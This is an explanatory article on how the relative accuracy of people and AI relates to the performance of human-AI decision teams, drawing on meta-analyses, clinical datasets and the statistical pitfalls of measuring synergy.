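# Relative human and AI accuracy as a moderator of human-AI team performance

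## What is compared when people, an AI and a human-AI team do the same task?

In research on human-AI collaboration, the "team" is usually one person making a decision with advice from an AI system, such as a doctor who reads a scan and sees a model's suggested diagnosis, or a crowdworker (someone who does small online tasks for pay) who judges whether a hotel review is fake. Relative accuracy is the gap between how well people do the task without the AI and how well the AI does it without them. Interest in that gap comes mostly from meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found that teams tended to do better than either the human or the AI alone when the human was more accurate, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. In newer experiments with generative AI,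 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people gained more from the AI when it was better at the task than they were.

### A typical experiment

*Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports a common kind of experiment. Its 144 participants, recruited online, each sorted 15 photographs into 16 categories such as airplane, dog and car. Digital noise made the photographs hard to recognise for both people and AI. For each photograph, participants first answered unaided, then saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final answer, which could match either earlier answer or neither. The experiment used two different AIs, each with its own group of participants. In the group with the ordinary AI, people working alone were wrong on about 30% of the photographs. The AI was wrong on 4 of the 15, or 26.7%. With the AI's advice, the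 same people were wrong on 24.7%.

The rest of the subject relies on three accuracies, all measured on the same task. H is the average accuracy of unaided people, A is the accuracy of the AI, and T is the average accuracy of people using the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues compute them by averaging each participant's score over the items, then averaging over participants. This reduces a study of 76 people and 15 photographs to three numbers, plus their standard deviations and the number of participants.

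*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the sequential design, where people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, from the concurrent design, where the item and the advice appear together. In a concurrent experiment, H has to be measured with a separate group of people or separate items. The concurrent design is closer to many real settings, where people don't write down an independent judgment before opening the software, and it avoids the risk that they cling to their first answer. However, it doesn't show what a person would have said without the AI.

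In both designs, the person normally makes the final decision. This was true of more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, so "team" here mostly means a person who can accept or reject the AI's advice, and rarely a division of labour.

### Three ways to score the team

A human-AI team's performance (T) can be judged against that of people alone (H), the AI alone (A), or the better of the two. Human augmentation is T − H, and AI augmentation is T − A. Synergy is T minus the larger of H and A, so it is positive only when the team outperforms both.

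Suppose people get 70% of items right, the AI gets 80%, and people working with the AI get 78%. The team is 8 percentage points more accurate than people alone and 2 points less accurate than the AI alone.

| Measure | Formula | H = 70, A = 80, T = 78 | Ordinary AI in Hemmer and colleagues (H ≈ 70, A ≈ 73, T ≈ 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human augmentation | T − H | +8 | about +5 |
| AI augmentation | T − A | −2 | about +2 |
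| Synergy | T − larger of H and A | −2 | about +2 |

Both +8 and −2 are correct descriptions of the first team, and which one matters is a practical question. If law or safety requires a human to make the decision, the AI alone is not an option and the 8-point gain is the relevant figure. If the AI could do the job unattended, adding the person costs 2 points of accuracy. Note also that negative synergy in this sense does not mean the team is worse than both partners: 78% lies between 70% and 80%. (Vaccaro and colleagues reserve the phrase "negative synergy" for teams that fall below both, which is a different and much harsher verdict.)

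Papers use similar terms for different comparisons, which can mislead readers. Hemmer and colleagues use "complementary team performance" for a team that beats both partners, which is synergy. Schoeffer and colleagues use "complementarity" for a team that beats the AI working alone, which is AI augmentation. If the human is the stronger partner, a team can show AI augmentation and still do worse than the human working alone.

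### Putting different experiments on one scale

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percentage accuracy, dollars of error in a house-price estimate, or marks out of seven for a written summary, so analysts can't combine all their results in percentage points. Instead, they usually divide each difference by the spread of scores. Hedges' g, for example, is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation (a combined estimate of how much individual scores vary within the two groups), with a correction for small samples. Where lower scores are better, as with errors, analysts flip the sign so that a positive g always means better performance.

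Suppose the 8-point gain came from comparing 20 people who worked unaided with another 20 who worked with the AI, and individual scores in each group had a standard deviation of 10 points. Dividing the gain by the standard deviation gives 8 / 10 = 0.80. The standard correction multiplies this by about 1 − 3/(4 × 38 − 1) = 0.98, where 38 is the total number of people minus two, so g is 0.78. By convention, a g of around 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

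An 8-point gain looks large when the standard deviation is 10 points, but if the standard deviation is 16 points, the same gain gives a g of 0.49, a medium effect. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) warn in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* that dividing by the standard deviation treats differences in spread between studies as differences in measurement scale, which is a mistake when the people in one study really are more varied than those in another.

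Test length also matters. If someone gets 70% right in the long run, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points on a 15-item test and about 2 on a 500-item test. Experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis ranged from roughly 15 to 500 images, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting does not account for this variation. A value of g therefore does not measure how many more decisions a team gets right.

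### Pooling, heterogeneity and moderators

A meta-analysis is essentially a weighted average. *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook for reviews of health research, describes the common scheme, which weights each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. If a large study has g = 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1, and a small one has g = 0.7 with a standard error of 0.2, their weights are 100 and 25, and the pooled g is 0.30.

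That calculation makes most sense if both studies estimate the same true effect, which is unlikely when one involves radiologists and the other hotel reviews. A random-effects meta-analysis assumes instead that the true effects differ between studies and follow a distribution, usually a normal one. It estimates the variance of that distribution, written τ² (tau squared), and adds it to each study's sampling variance before computing the weights. If τ² were 0.09 in the example, the weights would become 10 and about 7.7, and the pooled g would rise to 0.42 because the small study would count for nearly as much as the large one. (In practice, two studies are far too few to estimate τ²; the example uses two to keep the arithmetic short.) The pooled g now estimates the average of the true effects. Its confidence interval shows how precisely that average is estimated, and it can be narrow even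 when the true effects vary widely.

One experiment on human-AI teams often yields several results. It might test two kinds of explanation, for instance, and measure both accuracy and speed for each. The 2024 meta-analysis included 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, so its model has three levels to separate sampling error, variation among results from the same experiment, and variation between experiments.

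Heterogeneity is variation in results beyond what chance would produce. It is usually measured by I², the percentage of the variability in effect estimates that comes from real differences rather than sampling error. I² is roughly τ² / (τ² + the typical squared standard error). If τ² is 0.09, I² is 90% when the typical standard error is 0.1 and 50% when it is 0.3. The true effects are equally scattered in both cases, so I² alone gives little indication of how far apart they are. I² exceeds 90% in both meta-analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, one of synergy and one of human augmentation. Sampling error accounts for very little of the variation among these experiments, and their average is a poor forecast for any particular team.

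The natural next step is to look for a moderator, a characteristic with which the size of the effect varies. Meta-regression does this by fitting a line through studies in place of people. In its simplest form,

g = b₀ + b₁x + unexplained variation,

where each data point is one effect size and x is a characteristic of the study it came from. If x is H − A in percentage points, b₁ is the change in g that goes with each extra point of human advantage. If x is 1 when the human did better alone and 0 when the AI did, b₁ is the difference in average g between the two sets of results. Vaccaro and colleagues used the yes-or-no version. It is easy to read but coarse: an experiment with H at 70% and A at 71% lands in the same category as one with H at 50% and A at 90%.

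A moderator is also not necessarily a cause. Researchers can randomly assign participants to work with or without an AI, but they don't randomly assign experiments to have accurate humans. Deeks and colleagues therefore class all such comparisons between studies as observational, even when the individual studies were randomised.

### Three levels of relative accuracy

The claim that the human is more accurate than the AI can be about a study, a person or a decision, and it can be true of one and false of another within a single experiment.

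For a whole study, relative accuracy is the humans' average accuracy minus the AI's (H − A). In the photograph experiment, this difference was about −3 points with the ordinary AI, so a meta-analysis would classify the whole experiment as "AI better".

For an individual participant, relative accuracy is the difference between their unaided accuracy and the AI's. That AI got 11 of the 15 photographs right. A participant who got 13 right alone would be more accurate than the AI, and one who got 8 right would be much less accurate, though both would be in the same "AI better" experiment.

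For a single decision, accuracy is just whether each partner is right about that item. Hemmer and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary task of 25 items, on which the AI makes 13 mistakes and the human 15. Both are wrong on 5 items and both are right on 2. The AI is more accurate overall, but of the 18 items that only one of them gets right, the AI gets 10 and the human gets 8. Someone who always knew which partner to believe would get 20 items right, compared with 12 for the AI alone and 10 for the human alone.

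How human and AI errors overlap can matter more to a team's accuracy than the average accuracy of each. The second AI in the photograph experiment had extra training that steered it towards images people find difficult, and the researchers chose the 15 photographs so that it, like the first AI, got exactly 4 wrong. Unaided people scored about 70% in both groups, so overall relative accuracy was practically identical. But people were right where the AI was wrong in 6.4% of decisions with the ordinary AI and 24.8% with the second, and the teams' accuracy was 75% and 85% respectively.

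Reliance means whether a person adopts the AI's answer on a given item. It is most informative when the person and the AI disagree, since adopting an answer one already held changes nothing. Schoeffer and colleagues distinguish reliance from trust, which is an attitude to the system as a whole, and from the quality of the resulting decisions. Someone short of time may follow advice they do not much trust. People can also rely on the AI differently and score the same. If the AI is right on seven of ten yes-or-no questions, a person who accepts every answer scores 70%. A person who overrides one right answer and one wrong one also scores 70%, so T is the same for both.

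Sequential experiments can record reliance fairly directly, because the researcher has the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer. In a concurrent experiment, a final answer that matches the AI's may mean that the person deferred to the AI or that they would have given the same answer anyway. A meta-analysis of published averages lacks this detail whichever design the original studies used. The best-known evidence on relative accuracy comes from this kind of meta-analysis and compares whole studies, whereas people decide whether to rely on an AI one item at a time. Using study-level results to infer how people make those decisions risks the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages.

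## What have analyses across studies found?

Most cross-study evidence on relative accuracy comes from one dataset. In July 2023, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three databases (the ACM Digital Library, the Web of Science and the library of the Association for Information Systems) for experiments published between 1 January 2020 and 30 June 2023. They also followed citations to and from the papers that qualified. The search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 met the inclusion rules. Those papers describe 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes.

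To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed and in English, and it had to present an original experiment in which a person and an AI worked on a task together. It also had to give the number of participants and the standard deviation in each condition, or enough information to work them out. Finally, it had to report all three scores, H, A and T. This last rule matters most here because without A, nobody can compute synergy or say which partner was more accurate. It excludes the many experiments that tested only whether an AI tool helps its users, as well as tasks that neither partner can do alone.

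When a paper showed its results only in a graph, the team wrote to its authors and, if they didn't reply, used software to read the values off the plot. Several treatment groups in an experiment often share one control group, which makes their effect sizes correlated, so the three-level model also uses standard errors that allow for this.

### A small average loss

On average, human-AI teams performed slightly worse than the better of the two partners alone (pooled synergy g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). They outperformed unaided people by a medium to large margin (pooled human augmentation g = 0.64, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.74).

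The estimate for synergy is stable, staying between −0.28 and −0.19 when Vaccaro and colleagues dropped each effect size, experiment and paper in turn. It was −0.25 without 11 outliers and −0.21 without the values they had estimated. They tested for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print some results more readily than others, by checking whether less precise studies reported different effects. They found no sign of it for synergy. For human augmentation, less precise studies reported larger gains, so the estimate of 0.64 is probably somewhat too high.

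### The split by who did better alone

The researchers then ran a separate meta-regression for each of about a dozen study characteristics. Synergy was most strongly related to which partner had done better alone.

| Better partner alone | Effect sizes | Synergy, single regression (95% interval) | Synergy, separate models | I² within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | +0.39 | about 93% |
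| AI | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | −0.53 | 98.1% |

The single regression assumes that the true effects vary equally in both groups. Fitting a separate model to each group removes that assumption and lowers the estimated gain when humans outperform the AI from 0.46 to 0.39, but barely changes the estimated loss when the AI outperforms humans.

The test statistic for the difference was F(1,104) = 81.79. With two groups, the square root of F is the size of the difference divided by its standard error, so the gap of 1.00 between the two averages in the single regression is about nine standard errors. For comparison, the F for task type (making decisions or creating content) was 7.84.

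One experiment in the meta-analysis, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, found negative synergy on a task where the AI was more accurate than people and positive synergy on one where people were more accurate. It used the same interface, the same participant pool and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the team 69%, a synergy of −4 percentage points. On photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI again 73% and the team 90%, a synergy of +9 points. Thomas Malone, one of the meta-analysts, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a human who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing whom to trust, but the meta-analysis did not test this.

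As far as the supplement shows, the split was not preregistered. Researchers preregister an analysis by filing a dated plan in advance, so that they can't later pick whichever comparison came out best. In the supplement's list of moderators, Vaccaro and colleagues starred the ones they had preregistered, such as task type and participant type, but did not star "Who Performed Better?"

Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* records the referees' comments and the authors' replies. It shows that the manuscript the journal first reviewed, in 2023, covered only 25 papers and had no moderator analysis. One referee asked for a correlational analysis of what distinguishes studies with complementarity from studies without it, and the authors added one along with the larger dataset. Another referee later asked for the human-better and AI-better results separately, so the authors added the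 separate models in the table above.

The missing star is little reason to attribute the finding to chance. Even if the authors had tried a dozen moderators and reported only the best, the gap of nine standard errors would still be far beyond any conventional threshold after multiplying its p-value by twelve to compensate. But a significance test can't rule out that the definition of synergy helps create the gap, or that some other feature of the experiments is correlated with relative accuracy.

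The overall loss depends partly on which tasks and AIs researchers chose to study. The AI was the better partner in 249 of the 370 comparisons (67%). Weighting the two groups' averages, −0.54 and +0.46, by their shares of the comparisons gives −0.21, close to the pooled −0.23. If each partner had been better in half of the comparisons, the same averages would have given −0.04. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks and AIs studied may not resemble those in practical use.

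### Exceptions on both sides

Relative accuracy does not explain most of the differences between experiments, because results vary at least as much among comparisons where the AI was more accurate as they do across the whole dataset. I² is 98.1% for those comparisons and 97.7% for the whole dataset. Since I² also depends on how precise the individual estimates are, τ² is a better measure of the scatter. It is 1.25 for those comparisons and 1.19 for the whole dataset.

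A τ² of 1.25 means a standard deviation of about 1.1, roughly twice the average loss in that group. If the true effects are normally distributed, as the model assumes, about 32% of them are above zero. When the human is the better partner, synergy and human augmentation are the same comparison, and the supplement gives a τ² of 0.49 for augmentation. With an average of 0.39, this implies that about 29% of the true effects are below zero. These percentages are rough, because a few extreme experiments can inflate τ² and the real distribution may not be normal. Still, anyone using the split to predict whether a given team would beat both partners should expect to be wrong fairly often.

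The supplement's scatterplots show the exceptions more directly. They plot H against A for 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored on accuracy. A diagonal line marks equal accuracy, and colour shows whether synergy was positive (140 points) or negative (175). Synergy was mostly negative where the AI was more accurate and mostly positive where people were.

The captions don't count the exceptions, but the totals they give are enough to work out a minimum:

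- The team did worse than the better partner in 175 cases and worse than the AI in 150. In the remaining 25, the team beat the AI and still fell short of the better partner, who must therefore have been the human. So at least 25 of the 121 comparisons that humans won went against the pattern.
- That leaves at most 96 comparisons in which the human was better and synergy was positive. Since synergy was positive in 140 cases, the AI must have been the better partner in at least 44 of them.

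These are counts of estimates, and some of the signs will be due to chance, especially in small experiments.

Some exceptions are large. Lee and colleagues had physical therapists give an AI feedback on its analysis of a patient before the AI made the final assessment. The therapists alone were 75% accurate, the AI alone 87%, and the combination 93%. In a 2023 experiment by Hemmer and colleagues (not the photograph experiment in Section 1), an AI classified the images on which it expected to be more confident than a person and left the rest to people. People alone were 67% accurate, the AI alone 75%, and the combination 84%. Lai and colleagues found a smaller exception in a task where people were the stronger partner. Summaries written by people alone scored 5.8 out of 7, the AI's scored 4.7, and AI drafts edited by people scored 5.5, so people did slightly worse when they started from the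 AI's draft. These are the only three of the 106 experiments that fixed in advance which partner would do which part of the work.

The rest of the variation in results is largely unexplained. Vaccaro and colleagues expect moderators to act in combination, but 106 experiments are too few to detect this. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), which starts from the same meta-analysis, emphasizes whether participants get the chance to learn how to work with the AI.

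### AutoAnalysis and generative AI

The 2024 dataset stops seven months after the release of ChatGPT, so it contains little evidence about the systems people now use most. The same three researchers addressed this with AutoAnalysis, a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and repeat on a schedule as new papers appear. It covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators.

The agents run on OpenAI's GPT models. One screens titles and abstracts, and another finds the full text, decides whether the paper qualifies and extracts the means, standard deviations and sample sizes. The first candidate papers came from a search of two databases in June 2026 and from twelve recent reviews. At each update, a search agent looks up everything the included papers cite and everything that cites them.

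The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human augmentation was g = 0.53, based on 451 experiments, and synergy was g = −0.35, based on only 54 experiments with 171 effect sizes. The researchers had already complained in 2024 that studies of generative AI tended to report how people performed with and without the tool, but not how the tool performed alone.

The size of the loss is also less certain than in the earlier dataset. Vaccaro and colleagues flagged 8 of the 54 experiments as outliers. Without them, the synergy estimate moves from −0.35 to −0.20 but remains statistically significant (p = 0.004). Removing 49 outlying experiments changes the augmentation estimate only from 0.53 to 0.45.

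The update supports one part of the earlier result on relative accuracy. Whether the human or the AI did better alone moderated human augmentation (p = 0.007), with larger gains for people when the AI was the better partner, as in 2024. This test probably draws on far fewer than 451 experiments, because the regressions exclude any effect size with a missing moderator value, and readers usually can't tell which partner was better if a paper doesn't report the AI's score alone.

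The text of AutoAnalysis reports no such split for synergy, so it neither confirms nor contradicts, for generative AI, the 2024 finding that teams beat both partners when the human is more accurate. Without the split, the new average is also hard to interpret. If the group averages were still +0.46 when the human is more accurate and −0.54 when the AI is, the overall average would fall from about −0.21 to −0.35 if the share of comparisons in which the AI is more accurate rose from 67% to 81%, with no change in how well people and AI work together. Such a rise is plausible given how much the models have improved since 2023. But teams could equally have become worse at using a stronger partner, and the pooled average can't distinguish between the two explanations.

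The researchers treat all the moderator results as exploratory. They tested many characteristics, did not correct for the number of tests, and note that the characteristics overlap across experiments. A p-value of 0.007 is much weaker evidence against a chance result than the F of 81.79 was. With a dozen moderators, multiplying the p-value by the number of tests, as before, would raise it to 0.084, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Agreement with the 2024 result is a better reason to believe this finding than its p-value is.

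Vaccaro and colleagues checked the agents' work on a sample of 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), which they call "a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study". They also had a model from a different company, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, audit separate random samples of 30. Its decisions matched the agents' in 90% of cases at screening and 83% at full-text review. The screening disagreements were over borderline cases, and the full-text disagreements arose when the model couldn't obtain the paper. It found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes in the extracted data.

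Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but the true error rate could still be nearly one paper in ten. The extraction check is the relevant one for relative accuracy, because relative accuracy is calculated from two of the extracted means. Occasional random mistakes would mostly obscure the difference between the two groups and would be unlikely to create one.

### Reviews of medicine and creativity

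Two other recent syntheses come close to testing the pattern within a single field, where experiments resemble each other more. They do not establish whether it holds, mainly because they focus on comparing people with the AI to people without it.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians who used a language model with clinicians who worked alone. It included ten peer-reviewed studies, but each of the main pooled results comes from only two or three. Across two studies, clinicians with the model were 1.59 times as likely to diagnose correctly, but the 95% interval for this risk ratio ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the estimate is nearly uninformative. Combined scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, also pooled from two studies, were 4.88 percentage points higher with the model, with an interval from 0.65 to 9.12.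 The prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new setting would fall, ran from −31.65 to 41.42 points.

In the studies that also tested the model alone, Wang and colleagues found that clinicians using the model did not always outperform it. This fits the general finding that augmentation (outperforming the human alone) is much easier to achieve than synergy (outperforming both the human and the AI alone). The result can't show whether relative accuracy is the reason, because pools of this size are too small to test a moderator. A regression line through two studies fits them perfectly whatever the moderator is.

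*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 127 effect sizes from 28 studies with 8,214 participants. The studies measured how creative ideas were, using ratings or computed scores. Generative AI and unaided people scored about equally (g = −0.05), and people with AI scored higher than people without it (g = 0.27). Ideas from people who used AI were also much less varied (g = −0.86).

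The first two figures can't be combined to estimate how teams compare with the AI alone. The AI is 0.05 below people, and people with AI are 0.27 above them, but these averages come from largely different sets of studies, with different tasks, raters and language models. A study needed only one of the two comparisons to be included. The gap of about 0.32 therefore doesn't show synergy in a field where neither people nor AI have much of an advantage. Holzner and colleagues did not set out to compare teams with the AI alone. They looked for differences by language model, task and type of participant, but not by the relative performance of people and AI.

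The review's list of studies includes at least four that reported both kinds of comparison and so have the three scores needed for a small test of the pattern in creative work. However, those studies would not be fully independent of AutoAnalysis, which took its starting material from twelve reviews, including this one and the one by Wang and colleagues.

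## How much of the pattern comes from the way teams are scored?

Synergy compares the team with whichever partner did better alone, so its baseline changes at the point where the 2024 meta-analysis divides its results. When the AI is more accurate, synergy is T − A, and the average of −0.54 measures how far teams fell short of the AI. When people are more accurate, synergy is T − H, and the average of +0.46 measures how much people improved on their unaided work. Because the baselines differ, the gap of 1.00 between the two averages is not the effect of relative accuracy on any single quantity.

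### The same results against a fixed baseline

In their supplement, Vaccaro and colleagues also split the results for human augmentation and AI augmentation by whether the human or the AI did better alone. Each measure uses the same baseline in both groups.

| Measure | Human better alone (121 effect sizes) | AI better alone (249) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy (T − larger of H and A) | +0.46 | −0.54 | +1.00 |
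| Human augmentation (T − H) | +0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) | +0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) | −0.34 |
| AI augmentation (T − A) | +2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) | +2.73 |

(The 0.46 and 0.40 come from the same 121 comparisons and ought to match. They differ because of the single regression's assumption about scatter, described in Section 2. In the separate models, both are 0.39.)

Teams' gains over unaided people were larger when the AI was the stronger partner, while their gains over the AI alone were much larger when people were stronger. The claim that pairing helps when the human is stronger is therefore right in the sense that the team tends to beat both partners, but people get less out of the AI in those cases than when the AI is stronger.

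A more accurate AI offers people more correct answers to adopt, but it also raises the score the team has to beat. Unless people adopt nearly all of those answers, they can improve a great deal and still score below the AI. MIT Sloan presents the fake hotel reviews from Section 2 as a case where combining humans and AI did worse, because the team scored 4 points below the AI. But the team also scored 14 points above unaided people. On the bird photographs, the successful case in the same experiment, the gain over unaided people was only 9 points.

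A referee raised a version of this problem before publication. In the revised manuscript, the authors had called T − H "weak synergy". According to the review file from Nature Human Behaviour, the referee objected that when a strong AI improves a weaker person's performance, that is no more synergy than using Google or Word is. The authors then changed the term to "human augmentation".

The overlap between the measures also helps with AutoAnalysis, which doesn't split its synergy results by whether people or the AI were stronger. Among experiments that tested the AI alone, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were. When people were stronger, any gain over unaided people is synergy, so the positive half of the 2024 pattern looks weaker with generative AI. It may be missing altogether, because the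 wording leaves open whether the gain was small or zero.

A changing baseline can also distort the apparent effects of other moderators. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 2024 data and found that synergy was 0.34 higher in studies that told participants the correct answer after each case (95% interval −0.01 to 0.69). If people happened to be the better partner in 34 percentage points more of the comparisons from those studies, the gap of 1.00 between comparisons where people were better and those where the AI was better would produce the same difference even if feedback had no effect. Berger and colleagues added each of the original moderators to the model alongside feedback, and synergy remained higher with feedback in all 12 versions, so a difference in how often people were the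 better partner is probably not the whole explanation. But because the outcome was synergy, it remains unclear whether feedback was associated with larger gains over people alone or smaller losses against the AI.

### One fixed habit can produce both signs

It is tempting to read the split as evidence that people use AI well when they are good at a task and badly when they are not. The averages don't require that. Suppose that people always combine the two sets of answers in the same way, whoever is more accurate, and that the result is

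T = 0.7H + 0.3A + 5.

The weights place the team closer to the person than to the AI. The extra 5 points come from each partner catching some of the other's errors. If H is 70 and A is 80, T is 78, as in the example from Section 1, and synergy is −2. If H is 80 and A is 70, T is 82 and synergy is +2. Human augmentation is +8 in the first case and +2 in the second, and AI augmentation is −2 and +12. These results match the table above in every sign and in the order of the two groups on each measure, even though the people in this example never change how they treat the AI.

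The formula is only an illustration. A rule of this type fits the four averages for human and AI augmentation exactly, with a weight of about 0.9 on the person and a bonus of about 0.6 standard deviations, but both numbers are adjustable, so the exact fit isn't evidence for the rule. The example does show that the split in synergy alone isn't enough to distinguish a change in people's behaviour from a change in the baseline.

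The bonus is essential because without it the team's accuracy would always fall between that of its two members, and synergy could never be positive. Vaccaro and colleagues make this point about simple averages. Changing the baseline can explain why the two groups differ, but it can't explain why teams beat unaided people when the AI was the weaker partner. For that to happen, something in the combination has to add accuracy.

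### Seven clinical datasets

The change of baseline is easier to see in raw counts from medical studies. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compiles seven datasets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The AI was real in the colorectal and spinal studies and simulated in the others. The percentages below come from the paper's counts of right and wrong decisions.

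| Task | H | A | T | T − H | T − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76.3 | 80.2 | 77.3 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59.3 | 70.0 | 66.4 | +7.1 | −3.6 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73.0 | 83.5 | 77.9 | +4.9 | −5.6 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 77.7 | 80.8 | 80.3 | +2.6 | −0.5 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 82.6 | 80.0 | 84.2 | +1.6 | +4.3 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 76.9 | 72.9 | 80.2 | +3.4 | +7.3 |
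| Spinal X-rays | 78.8 | 77.8 | 88.2 | +9.4 | +10.4 |

Synergy was negative in the first four datasets, where the AI was more accurate, and positive in the last three, where the clinicians were. This matches the 2024 pattern exactly. Yet the clinicians improved in all seven. Their average gain was 3.9 points where the AI was more accurate and 4.8 points where they were. The second figure falls to 2.5 without the spinal study, which is by far the smallest. Seven datasets are too few to tell whether clinicians gain more when the AI is more accurate or when they are.

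Campagner and colleagues describe the four failures as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI inhibits synergy by making people less willing to correct it. The counts are weak evidence of that reluctance. In the bleeding study, clinicians who disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer were right 410 times and wrong 649 times, which accounts for most of the shortfall against the AI. But a more accurate AI makes fewer errors for clinicians to catch and gives more correct answers for them to reject, so the ratio of right to wrong would get worse even if they kept their own answers as often as before. Showing that clinicians become less willing to correct the AI would take evidence that they override it less often when it is stronger.

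### Chance errors in H and A

Every study tests a limited number of people on a limited number of items, so the measured H and A both depend partly on chance. This affects the results in two ways.

The first comes from taking the larger score, which is more likely to be one that came out too high by chance. Suppose people and the AI are both truly 75% accurate, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 4 points. The larger score equals the average of the two, which is expected to be 75, plus half the distance between them. The difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 4 × √2 = 5.7 points, so the expected distance is about 4.5 points, and half of that is 2.3. The expected larger score is therefore about 77.3, and a team that is truly 75% accurate will appear, on average, to do 2.3 points worse than the better of the two alone.

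This bias always lowers synergy, but it shrinks quickly as the true gap between the partners grows. With the same standard errors, it is about 0.6 points if the true gap is 5 points and 0.1 if the gap is 10. It is also small compared with the meta-analysis's average loss of 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better. If both scores were as noisy as an average over 20 people, the bias would be at most 0.13 standard deviations, and with 76 people it would be at most 0.06.

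Short tests could make the problem worse, because luck affects an AI's score on 15 items as much as a person's. But people who follow the AI share some of its luck, so the team's score partly rises and falls with the AI's, which reduces the distortion in T − A.

The second effect arises because the measured H both helps determine a study's group and is subtracted from T to give human augmentation. If the unaided participants did unusually well by luck, the study is more likely to count as "human better" and the gain from the AI looks smaller. The same applies to A and AI augmentation.

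Suppose the team in the example above is truly 78% accurate, 3 points better than either partner. In studies where people happen to outscore the AI, the expected H is 77.3 and the expected A is 72.7, so the team appears to gain 0.7 points over people and 5.3 over the AI. In studies where the AI happens to outscore people, the team appears to gain 5.3 points over people and 0.7 over the AI. Anyone comparing the two sets of studies would conclude that people gain far more when the AI is the better partner, though the two partners are equally accurate in every study and the true gain is always 3 points.

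Chance error therefore exaggerates the differences between groups on both fixed baselines, including the finding that people gain more when the AI is stronger. It is unclear how much of the 0.34 difference is due to chance error, because that depends on how many studies had humans and AI with similar accuracy. The problem should be smaller when the same people work with and without the AI, as they did for 198 of the 370 effect sizes, because an unusually able sample raises both T and H.

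Synergy, by contrast, is 0.7 in both sets of studies in the example, so chance lowers it in both without creating a split. If A is noisier than H, as it may be on short tests, synergy falls further where the AI appears better, which could widen the split. But both effects lower the average where people appear better, so they are poor explanations for a result of +0.46 there.

Publication bias is a more plausible threat to that number. When people outperform the AI, synergy is the same as human augmentation, and less precise studies reported larger gains in human augmentation.

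### The same problem in medicine

Medical statisticians encountered the second effect decades ago, when they asked whether treatments work better in trials with sicker patients. They commonly measure how sick the patients were by the rate of bad outcomes in the control group, known as the baseline risk. But they also calculate the treatment effect by comparing the treated group with that same control group. If the control group does badly by chance, the patients will seem to be at higher risk and the treatment will seem more effective.

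In the BMJ in 1996, Sharp, Thompson and Altman warned that such analyses could lead to seriously flawed conclusions. They found that a popular alternative, plotting the event rate in the treated group against the rate in the control group, avoids subtracting one rate from the other but is still open to bias in most circumstances. Van Houwelingen, Arends and Stijnen (2002) explain in *Advanced methods in meta-analysis* that this bias arises because random error in the variable on the horizontal axis flattens the fitted slope.

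Their remedy is to model the two groups together. Each trial has a true control risk and a true treated risk, which the model treats as a pair drawn from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The observed risks equal the true ones plus sampling error, whose size is known from each trial. The model estimates how the true risks vary together, excluding sampling error, and uses this to compute the slope. In a set of examples, approximate and exact versions of the method gave much the same results.

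They applied the correction to 13 trials of the BCG vaccine against tuberculosis. On the log-odds scale, the true risk among the vaccinated rose by 0.73 for each unit of true risk among the unvaccinated. A slope below 1 means that the vaccine worked better where tuberculosis was more common. Baseline risk explained 54% of the variation in the vaccine's effect. The relation remained after the correction, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the finding because of the shared error instead of redoing the analysis.

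Work on corrections has continued. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* (2021) compares several techniques, and *Modeling the Role of Baseline Risk and Additional Study‐Level Covariates in Meta‐Analysis* (2025) considers baseline risk together with other trial characteristics.

For human-AI teams, unaided people are the control group and people with the AI are the treated group. The AI's own score, A, adds a complication because it also has error. A comparable model would jointly estimate the true H, A and T of each experiment, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues sorted experiments by their observed scores. Sharp and colleagues preferred the simpler solution of relating the treatment effect to patient characteristics recorded at the start of the trial. The equivalent here would be to test participants' skill separately, on items not used to calculate T − H.

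### The AI's standard deviation

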